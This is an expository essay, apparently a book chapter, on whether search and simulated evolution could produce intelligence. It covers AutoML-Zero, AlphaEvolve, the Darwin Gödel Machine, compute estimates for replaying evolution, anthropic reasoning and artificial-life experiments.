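In chess, better guidance can make up for a slower search. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second. Chess experts had helped design its rules for evaluating positions and its library of openings, so it did not rely on brute force alone, although people often describe it that way. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system from 2017, examined only tens of thousands of positions a second, but it beat the leading chess program of the time, which examined tens of millions. AlphaZero used a neural network to decide which moves were worth considering. The network had learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

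#### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) came closer to a search for intelligence itself, because it searched for learning algorithms. Its programs could use 65 operations, most of them no harder than high-school mathematics and none specific to machine learning. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers.

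Even with the search restricted to the necessary operations and the right program lengths, only about one random program in 10 million fitted a straight-line relationship at least as well as the standard method. On other simple tasks, the figure was as low as one in a trillion. Random search found no good programs once the data followed a curved relationship.

An evolutionary search did much better. It repeatedly took the best program from a small random sample, copied it with a random change and removed the oldest program from the population. In the restricted setting, it rediscovered a two-layer neural network together with backpropagation, the standard method for training one. The program it found has 14 instructions. Each needs about six bits to name one of the 65 operations and perhaps nine more for its inputs and output, so the whole program takes very roughly 200 bits to specify.

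The largest runs used 10,000 processes, each testing 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. A run usually lasted five days, long enough to test between 9 trillion and 43 trillion programs. A blind search of the same size could try every possible program only up to a length of about 45 bits. Starting from empty programs, one such run produced an algorithm that told images from two categories apart with 84.1% accuracy across pairs of categories, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

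Human knowledge still shaped the result. People chose the three-part structure, included operations on vectors and matrices, and shrank the images to speed up tests. Real and colleagues acknowledge that their language could not express some techniques that the best models of the time relied on. The search also mostly rediscovered ideas that researchers had published decades earlier. The experiment is good evidence that evolution can assemble a learning algorithm from simple parts, but weak evidence that it can find a better one than people have.

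#### Puzzles from the ARC collection

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet published it in 2019 as a test that would resist memorisation. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of operations on grids. A person had written those operations, over a hundred of them, after studying the puzzles.

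In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt replaced the hand-written operations with a language model, GPT-4o, which wrote thousands of Python programs per puzzle. By keeping only the programs that reproduced the examples, Greenblatt solved about half of a public set. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) note in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that many of the best ARC methods also choose from a large set of generated programs. Thousands of programs is a tiny number for a brute-force search. Blind enumeration would use up 8,000 attempts on programs of 13 bits, which is less than two characters.

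#### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines a language model with simulated evolution (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A user supplies a starting program and an automatic way of scoring new versions. The system sends the model some of the best programs so far, the model generates changes, and the system scores the results and stores them for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method Volker Strassen published 56 years earlier. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In another project, it searched for Ramanujan graphs, a kind of network that theorists use to prove that certain problems are hard. It found graphs with as many as 163 nodes, compared with 10 in earlier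 computer searches, according to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*.

The language model provides most of the search's guidance. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used smaller models and needed millions of suggestions, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. AlphaEvolve can also evolve programs several hundred lines long (tens of thousands of bits). Novikov and colleagues also found that results improve with better underlying models.

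Gideoni and colleagues tested how much the evolutionary part contributes. They ran three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, using the same family of language models and $20 per problem. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The second just asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The third showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Elaborate search may still matter on some problems. AlphaEvolve found a way to fit 593 spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions, all touching it, and neither simple method got past 438, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

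The way people set up the problem made more difference. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to search a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same budget. That gain is about 20 times as large, and it came from a change made by human mathematicians. Expert advice in the instructions also helped ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem. It found the best known result in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

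Other users report similar experiences. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on using such tools to speed up computer systems, found that a search could stagnate if its starting program was too simple, or be limited to minor adjustments if that program was too good.

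AlphaEvolve has also improved the computing systems it runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made one important calculation in the Gemini language models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. It also took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, which had previously taken people months. These are useful savings on well-defined tasks, but they are still far from finding an intelligent program.

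#### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will be an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system's coding agent is a language model plus the software that lets it read, edit and run programs. The agent modifies that software, and the system scores the new version on programming tasks. The system archives every working version, and even mediocre ones can be chosen for further modification, because a change that achieves little now may make a later one possible.

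After 80 new versions, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark. The system did worse when the researchers either removed the archive or stopped the agents from improving the agent that makes the changes.

Eighty attempts is very few for a brute-force search. The knowledge of how to write better software came from the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the system did not retrain. In the same month, Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, which by the company's figures solved about 72% of the SWE-bench tasks with similarly basic tools. One ordinary model upgrade therefore achieved more than the whole search, though the two kinds of improvement can be combined.

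Later systems let the search change more of itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys, rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, because an agent that programs well doesn't always produce descendants that do. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also modify the procedure they use to make modifications. The same paper notes that no feasible version of the Gödel machine existed until powerful language-model agents arrived.

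### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for relying on computing power in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Researchers kept putting their own understanding of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs, which helped at first, but simpler systems with more computing power later overtook them. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

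AlphaZero fits Sutton's argument very well, since it replaced centuries of chess theory with self-play, and so does the progress of language models since 2019. But the argument does not support blind search. In the successes described above, extra computing power helped when it was used to learn what to try next, or at least to build on partial successes. Where neither was possible, as in AutoML-Zero's random search on curved data, trillions of attempts would have been wasted.

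Learned guidance also comes from computation, which blurs the line between computing power and insight. A language model's ability to guess which program to try next comes from a training run of perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP, and a bigger run generally gives better guidance. But somebody first had to find the learning algorithm, and language models also need a huge body of human writing. AlphaZero managed without human examples, but only because the rules of a board game provide a perfect test and unlimited practice.

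Program search is therefore best seen as part of software progress rather than an alternative to it. As language models improve, guided search will probably find better algorithms, including better ways to train language models, and may well contribute to superintelligence that way. Blind search would remain hopeless even with a computer the size of the universe, unless an intelligent program can be extremely short.

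## How much computing would it take to repeat the evolution of intelligence?

As far as anyone knows, natural selection is the only search that has produced human-level intelligence from scratch. It did so without a plan or any understanding of brains, so several writers have concluded that human engineers should be able to do it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who began making this argument in the 1970s, compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people mastered it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, and if evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

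Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of the argument. In the first, a blind process found intelligence, so it can't be very hard to find, and engineers will probably find it too, by whatever method they choose. This version depends on how good engineers are at solving hard problems, and evolution provides no evidence about that. Someone with enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument. In the second version, engineers rerun evolution's search once computers can carry out as much selection as nature did. That would take little insight into intelligence but an enormous amount of computing.

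### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Most of the history of life doesn't matter for this calculation. Computers run on electricity, for example, so engineers would not have to evolve the chemistry that powers cells. Shulman and Bostrom count only the period since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. They also count neurons instead of animals, because testing every candidate is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computing, and testing an animal's intelligence plausibly means running its brain while it develops and learns.

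Their estimate multiplies three numbers:

- About 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any one time. The world has some 10¹⁹ insects, and giving each of them the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴. This is generous, because most small insects may have only a few thousand. Another factor of ten covers all other animals.
- The simulation runs a billion times faster than nature, so that a billion years take one year.
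- Each neuron costs between 1 and about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s and an electrically realistic one about 1.2 million. Modelling the separate parts of each neuron costs 1,000 to 10,000 times more than the realistic model. Modelling groups of neurons together costs 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one.

With the neuron model that needs the most computing, the product is 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰, or 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, which matches the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range. With the model that needs the least, it is 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1, or 10³⁴ FLOP/s, which comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP over the year. Their low end is 10³¹ FLOP/s. This looks like a slip, because it is a thousand times lower than their own inputs imply and would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes.

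The correction makes an already poor prospect worse. When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. At that pace, supercomputers would have needed about 100 years to reach the printed figure and 120 to reach the corrected one.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a report on AI timelines. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) sets out the calculation. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, and evolution lasted about 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

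Cotra's figure is a total, while Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates for a simulation lasting one year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so their corrected low end comes to only three times Cotra's total. The agreement is partly luck. Cotra's nematodes, with around 300 neurons each, have far fewer neurons in total than Shulman and Bostrom's insects, but each nematode neuron takes about 30 times as much computing to simulate.

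The world's installed AI chips have a combined peak speed of roughly 10²³ FLOP/s. Running at that speed without a break, they would need about 32 billion years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP, more than twice the age of the universe. Intelligence took less than a billion years to evolve, so the simulation would take at least 30 times as long.

### What would make it cheaper?

Natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence because it rewards survival and reproduction rather than intelligence itself. A better brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, and animals that die young have little time to benefit from being able to learn. Much of the selection acted on traits other than intelligence, as in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal.

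Engineers could avoid much of this. They could select directly for reasoning, using tests that get gradually harder, and breed candidates in abstract worlds such as games or mathematical problems. A good test might also need far less computation than running a brain for a lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom think such shortcuts could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but admit they have no good basis for choosing between these figures. The table shows how long all of today's AI chips would need in each case.

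| Estimate | No savings | 5 orders of magnitude | 10 orders | 25 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as printed | 100 million years | 1,000 years | 4 days | Under a microsecond |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end corrected | 100 billion years | 1 million years | 10 years | Under a microsecond |
| Cotra | 32 billion years | 320,000 years | 3 years | Under a microsecond |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 10²¹ years | 10¹⁶ years | 100 billion years | 1 hour |

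The answer depends almost entirely on how much engineers could reduce the computation. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would shrink Cotra's total to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about five seconds. Researchers have run evolutionary algorithms for much longer than that without getting anything close to general intelligence, so either known methods reduce the computation by much less or the starting figure is too low. Engineers would need a reduction of 15 orders of magnitude to bring Cotra's total down to the size of a frontier training run, about 10²⁶ FLOP.

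Even if engineers skipped the early stages of evolution and started with a simulated ape, replaying the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would take 600,000 years on today's chips. Fewer than 10 million humans were alive at any time before agriculture. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, simulating 10 million brains in real time would take 10²² FLOP/s, and today's chips could run the simulation ten times faster than real time. A smaller population would cut the time in proportion, but might also evolve more slowly.

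Trained models are the best evidence that intelligence is possible with far less computation than evolution used. On Cotra's figures, the animals alive at any moment perform 10²⁵ FLOP every second, so GPT-4's training used about as much computation as two seconds of evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt observe that someone who took this comparison literally would expect very little from such a model. However, GPT-4 learned from text written by people, whose intelligence evolution had already produced, so we can't infer from its training how much computation a search would need to reach the same level without human examples.

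### What would make it more expensive?

These estimates cover only brains, but an animal's brain is useful only in a body that interacts with an environment. Using real robots would avoid the need to simulate physics, but the robots would have to live in real time. Shulman and Bostrom point out that important evolutionary developments might then take millions of years, even if someone could build robots that survived and reproduced in the wild.

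Ahuja and Schmidt collected several estimates of the computing needed to simulate an environment. The lowest, from the forecaster Nuño Sempere, is based on the computer game *Minecraft*. The game's recommended hardware would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it ran for the whole of evolutionary history. A detailed simulation of the Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both figures are tiny compared with 10⁴¹.

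But that *Minecraft* computer serves only one player. If each of Cotra's 10²¹ nematodes needed its own environment of the same quality, simulating the environments would take 50 million times as much computing as simulating the brains, and the total would be about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The computing needed therefore depends on how much of the world the animals can share, as well as on how detailed it is.

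A blogger known as Meandering Moose estimated that simulating every atom would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The blogger started with 10¹⁰ people of 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover the rest of nature, and allowed one operation per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt think one operation is far too few, since atoms affect each other. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone would need such detail, because the best environment for evolving intelligence is probably not the one that copies nature most closely.

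The researcher Ege Erdil based an estimate on the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Used to process information at the greatest efficiency physics allows, that energy could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a year. Erdil then made rough reductions for higher temperatures, inefficient processes and energy that did nothing for evolution, and arrived at 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. This is a plausible ceiling on the computing that took place in nature, but a simulation could need more, because simulating a physical process can take much more energy than the process itself.

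### Was Earth just lucky?

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that intelligence evolves fairly easily on a planet like Earth. Our own existence may not be evidence for this. Even if intelligence appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone able to ask how hard it was to evolve would live on one of those planets. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observations require an observer. If intelligence is that rare, rerunning Earth's history once would almost certainly not produce it, and the estimates above would be far too low.

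#### Two ways to reason about it

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads, but only 1% of people would be after tails, so the self-sampling assumption makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number cancels that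 advantage, so the chance of heads is one half.

The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions lead to very different conclusions about evolution. All evolved observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rarely that happens, so under self-sampling we learn nothing about how rare it is from the fact that it evolved on ours. Self-indication favors easy evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ over the hypothesis that the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which outweighs almost any evidence. Even if everything else made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more likely, someone who accepted self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false.

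However, self-indication doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. It counts only observers who, like us, see a planet that took about 4.5 billion years to produce intelligence and a sky with no visible aliens. If intelligence appeared quickly and everywhere, there would be fewer such observers.

Many people will be suspicious of such a strong conclusion about biology when it relies on almost no biological evidence. Self-indication also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, then it certainly does. Those who reject self-indication for these reasons have to look at the details of evolutionary history.

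#### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Selection effects guarantee that we will find intelligence among our own ancestors, but not anywhere else. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours. Finding it on Earth raises the odds of the 100% hypothesis over the 1% hypothesis by a factor of 100, because humans could have evolved without it. The same reasoning applies to intelligent animals outside the human line.

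The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to the non-human great apes on several measures. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore doesn't look extremely hard.

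This evidence doesn't cover every step in the evolution of human intelligence. These animals' shared ancestors evolved nervous systems only once, so that step could still have been a fluke, as could the evolution of some obscure gene that all later brains depend on. Octopus brains might also work in ways that can't scale up to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't scale up to do chemistry. No other species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the last stage is hard, since the first species to reach it may prevent others from following.

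#### How many lucky steps?

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve than planets usually stay habitable. It took about 4 billion years on Earth, out of a habitable period of perhaps 5.5 billion. There is no obvious reason why the typical time should be close to a planet's habitable lifetime, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared much earlier. The typical time is therefore probably much longer, and Earth was a lucky exception.

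The same timing limits how many lucky steps there could have been. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps, one after another, within time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that produce intelligence before their habitable period *T* runs out, the share that do so by time *t* is therefore (*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

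Humans appeared after about 80% of the time Earth had for evolving intelligence, assuming that 1.1 billion years remain. If intelligence required one hard step, meaning an improbable evolutionary breakthrough, 80% of the planets where it evolved would have produced it at least this early. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% would have. With a hundred, the share would be roughly one in three billion. Evolution therefore can't have depended on hundreds of hard steps, unless the estimate of Earth's remaining time is badly wrong. Under the same model, it is also very unlikely that more than one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

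We can infer almost nothing about how hard each step was from its timing. Hanson compares this to picking several locks by trial and error within an hour. The few people who succeed open a lock that normally takes 100 hours about as fast as one that normally takes ten, because anyone slower ran out of time. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit Earth's history as well as one with odds of one in ten.

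Erdil estimated that allowing for such luck adds at most six orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor, which would raise it to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The estimate relies on a model by Hanson in which advanced, expanding civilisations arise on only about one planet in 10²⁰, after perhaps six hard steps. The extra computing needed is much less than a factor of 10²⁰ because a simulated planet need not become uninhabitable, so the simulation can run for longer. With six hard steps, the chance of success grows with the sixth power of the time available, so running one simulation about 2,000 times longer raises the chance as much as running 10²⁰ separate ones. The result depends heavily on the number of steps, and with only one, the full factor of 10²⁰ would apply.

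### Biological anchors as a forecast

Cotra's report was a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. It estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford it. It used six biological comparisons, or anchors, three of which differ only in how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The evolution anchor was a rough upper limit, and Cotra did not expect anyone to rerun evolution.

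| Anchor | Median training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| A neural network on the scale of the brain (three versions) | Roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP | 65% |
| A brain-like system with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | Roughly 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| All nervous systems since they first evolved | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
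| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

The first figure is about 10,000 times Cotra's estimate of what the brain computes over those years. Cotra expected engineers to be less efficient than nature, and also gave little or no weight to amounts of computation that developers could already afford, since nobody had yet built such a system with them. Cotra then combined the anchors with trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms, and arrived at a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. Epoch AI's summary gives a probability of about 78% that it will arrive by 2100.

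Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that progress depends on new kinds of algorithm that nobody can foresee, so the computation used by brains or by evolution has little bearing on when AI will arrive.

In the discussion beneath the post, Carl Shulman replied that computing power has historically grown by many orders of magnitude and research effort by only a few, and that studies of past progress tend to attribute more of it to hardware. Better hardware also lets researchers run more experiments and discover which algorithms work at large scale. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, asked whether any amount of computing power would let a chatbot like the 1960s program Eliza compete with GPT-3. It is a good question, because no plausible amount of hardware would have made Eliza competitive.

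Paul Christiano's figures for chess suggest that whether hardware or software mattered more depends on the measure. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000, so by that measure hardware mattered more. But no practical amount of hardware would have brought the 1995 algorithms up to the 2015 standard, and by that measure software mattered more.

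Five years later, neither Cotra's date nor Yudkowsky's main objection has held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that progress has mostly come from larger versions of existing methods, as Cotra assumed, without the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky seemed to predict. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, based largely on one study of image recognition, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Together with more spending and cheaper chips, this made the effective computing power available for training grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With the new figures, a later version of Cotra's model puts human-level AI at around 2030.

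The evolution anchor contributed little to the error. Astral Codex Ten notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them barely changes the forecast. The faster progress also does not bring a replay of evolution much closer, because most of the efficiency gains came from better ways of training neural networks, which a simulation of natural selection would not use.

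## What has evolved in simulated worlds so far?

Nobody can simulate evolution at nature's scale, but researchers have been evolving small populations in computers since 1953. That year, Nils Aall Barricelli studied "numerical organisms", patterns of numbers that spread along a row of cells by simple rules. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) returned to the idea in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* because they think organisms that merge may help explain how complexity keeps growing.

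A digital ecosystem works much like a natural one. Its organisms are usually short programs that copy themselves, and random errors make some copies different from their parents. Memory and processor time are limited, so the programs that copy themselves fastest or survive longest leave the most descendants. In some worlds this competition is the only form of selection, while in others the designer adds a fitness function, a test that determines which organisms survive and reproduce.

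Many researchers in this field, known as artificial life, hope to achieve open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms without levelling off. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers do not fully agree on how to define it. *TerraLingua* (2026) gives part of the reason: most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, but an open-ended system produces kinds of novelty that nobody anticipated.

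### Tierra and Sims's creatures

Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and released it into a shared memory called Tierra. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time, with no other goal. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), they diversified into forms that included parasites and symbiotic partners. The best-known parasite had only 45 instructions. It had lost the code for copying itself and ran a neighbour's instead.

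Ray did not design the parasites, so they are a good example of what competition alone can produce. But they succeeded by doing less than their ancestors, and nothing in Tierra rewarded a program for solving harder problems. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) cites an early prediction that artificial life would be the most important event in history since humans appeared, and reports that the field has since become more modest.

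In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and brains of simulated creatures together. The creatures were made of jointed blocks with simple control networks, and lived in a three-dimensional world with simulated physics. Sims selected them for swimming, walking, jumping or following a light, and in a second study for winning control of a cube from an opponent. A typical run had 300 creatures and lasted about 100 generations. The creatures evolved many convincing ways to move, including some that no animal uses, but they only had to perform the task Sims scored them on.

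### How Avida evolved a complex function

Avida, a later system, gives its programs extra processor time for useful calculations. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to test whether evolution could build a complicated function from simpler ones (*The evolutionary origin of complex features*). Each population had room for 3,600 programs, which all started as copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could reproduce but could not calculate anything.

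Lenski and colleagues rewarded programs for performing nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match. The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, and EQU requires at least five uses of it. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Performing the simplest functions doubled a program's supply of processor time, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

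When Lenski and colleagues rewarded all nine functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. They then withdrew the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved it, so no particular step was essential. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations tested more variants, averaging about 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded.

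The 26 available instructions can form nearly 10²⁷ different 19-instruction programs, far too many to try blindly. Because partial success was rewarded, about half of the populations found EQU with only millions of tests.

Some steps toward EQU reduced fitness. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, the mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When they reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. A search that accepted only improvements would have missed this solution.

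The experiment is strong evidence that selection can build complex functions, but its designers knew which simpler functions to reward. These are easy to identify in logic, where every function can be built from NANDs. Nobody knows a similar series of steps leading to general intelligence.

### Programs that began to copy themselves

Tierra and Avida both started with a hand-written ancestor. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Each string was treated as a program in a language where only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In every round, or epoch, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran the result and separated them again. A running program could overwrite parts of itself and its partner, and there was no fitness function.

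Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. In a related experiment based on the instructions of a real processor, the Z80, better replicators displaced the early ones by using instructions that copy whole blocks of memory.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote each other. Replicators took over about as often without random mutation, and only three runs in 1,000 had a takeover within 128 epochs, which suggested that the random starting programs seldom contained a replicator. But the researchers could detect a replicator only after it had spread. When they planted a working one, it took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time, which suggests that many others probably appeared and died unnoticed.

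Two of the same researchers later helped build a detector for individual replicators, and it changed the conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) compared the original system with simply generating random programs.

| Method | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Programs rewrite each other | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
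| Random bytes, in the proportions the original system writes before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful data byte made more common | 94,000 |

The best random method needed about a fiftieth as many programs as the original system to find a replicator. Knierim and colleagues put the gain at 25-fold, apparently because they counted each interaction once, although it produces two programs to test. They also prevented programs from assembling long chains of previously copied pieces, and replicators still appeared but no longer took over. Interaction between programs therefore helps a replicator spread, but it is not an unusually good way to find one.

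This makes the original result less remarkable as a step towards intelligence. One success in 29 million amounts to guessing about 25 bits correctly, which a blind search can easily do. The harder question is what replicators evolve into afterwards, and so far they have mostly become better at copying themselves.

### Hide-and-seek and POET

The agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment learned instead of reproducing, but competition still pushed them to improve. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders gained a point at each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise. Seekers got the opposite score, and neither side earned points for using the objects.

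The players first learned to run and chase. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps far away. Baker and colleagues expected progress to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulation let players move a box they were holding while standing on it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before the seekers could move.

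It is impressive that one simple rule produced six distinct stages of strategy, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the possible strategies in this world are limited and that the game will probably not go beyond the sixth stage.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, changed the world along with its inhabitants. POET begins with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. It repeatedly makes altered copies of its obstacle courses, with changes such as wider gaps or taller stumps, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. POET trains a separate walker on each course and regularly checks whether a walker from another course would do better there. A run with 20 active courses took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

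Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had created and solved. On three of these, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed for success. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they had learned to stop in front of obstacles. Training them on steadily harder versions of a course, with the same amount of computing, did not match POET's results either. Skills learned on apparently unrelated courses were important.

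POET's worlds were still very simple. The program could vary only gaps, stumps, steps and the roughness of the ground, so running it for longer would never have produced a problem that required language. A successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original also struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

### Artificial life with trained models

Recent projects often rely on the intelligence of models trained on human data. ASAL, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI helped to develop, uses a model trained on images and captions to assess simulated worlds. One version searches for settings under which a world keeps producing images that are new by the model's measure. This saves people from watching thousands of simulations, but a world can keep looking different without its inhabitants becoming more intelligent.

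*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by researchers at the company and MIT, used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share a memory and try to make each other crash. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors. Without evolution, a warrior written by the model beat only 1.7% of human-written ones on average. After separate evolutionary runs against each of 294 human warriors, the resulting collection could beat or tie with 96.3% of them. However, each evolved warrior had adapted to its own opponent, and a typical one could beat or tie with only 27.9%.

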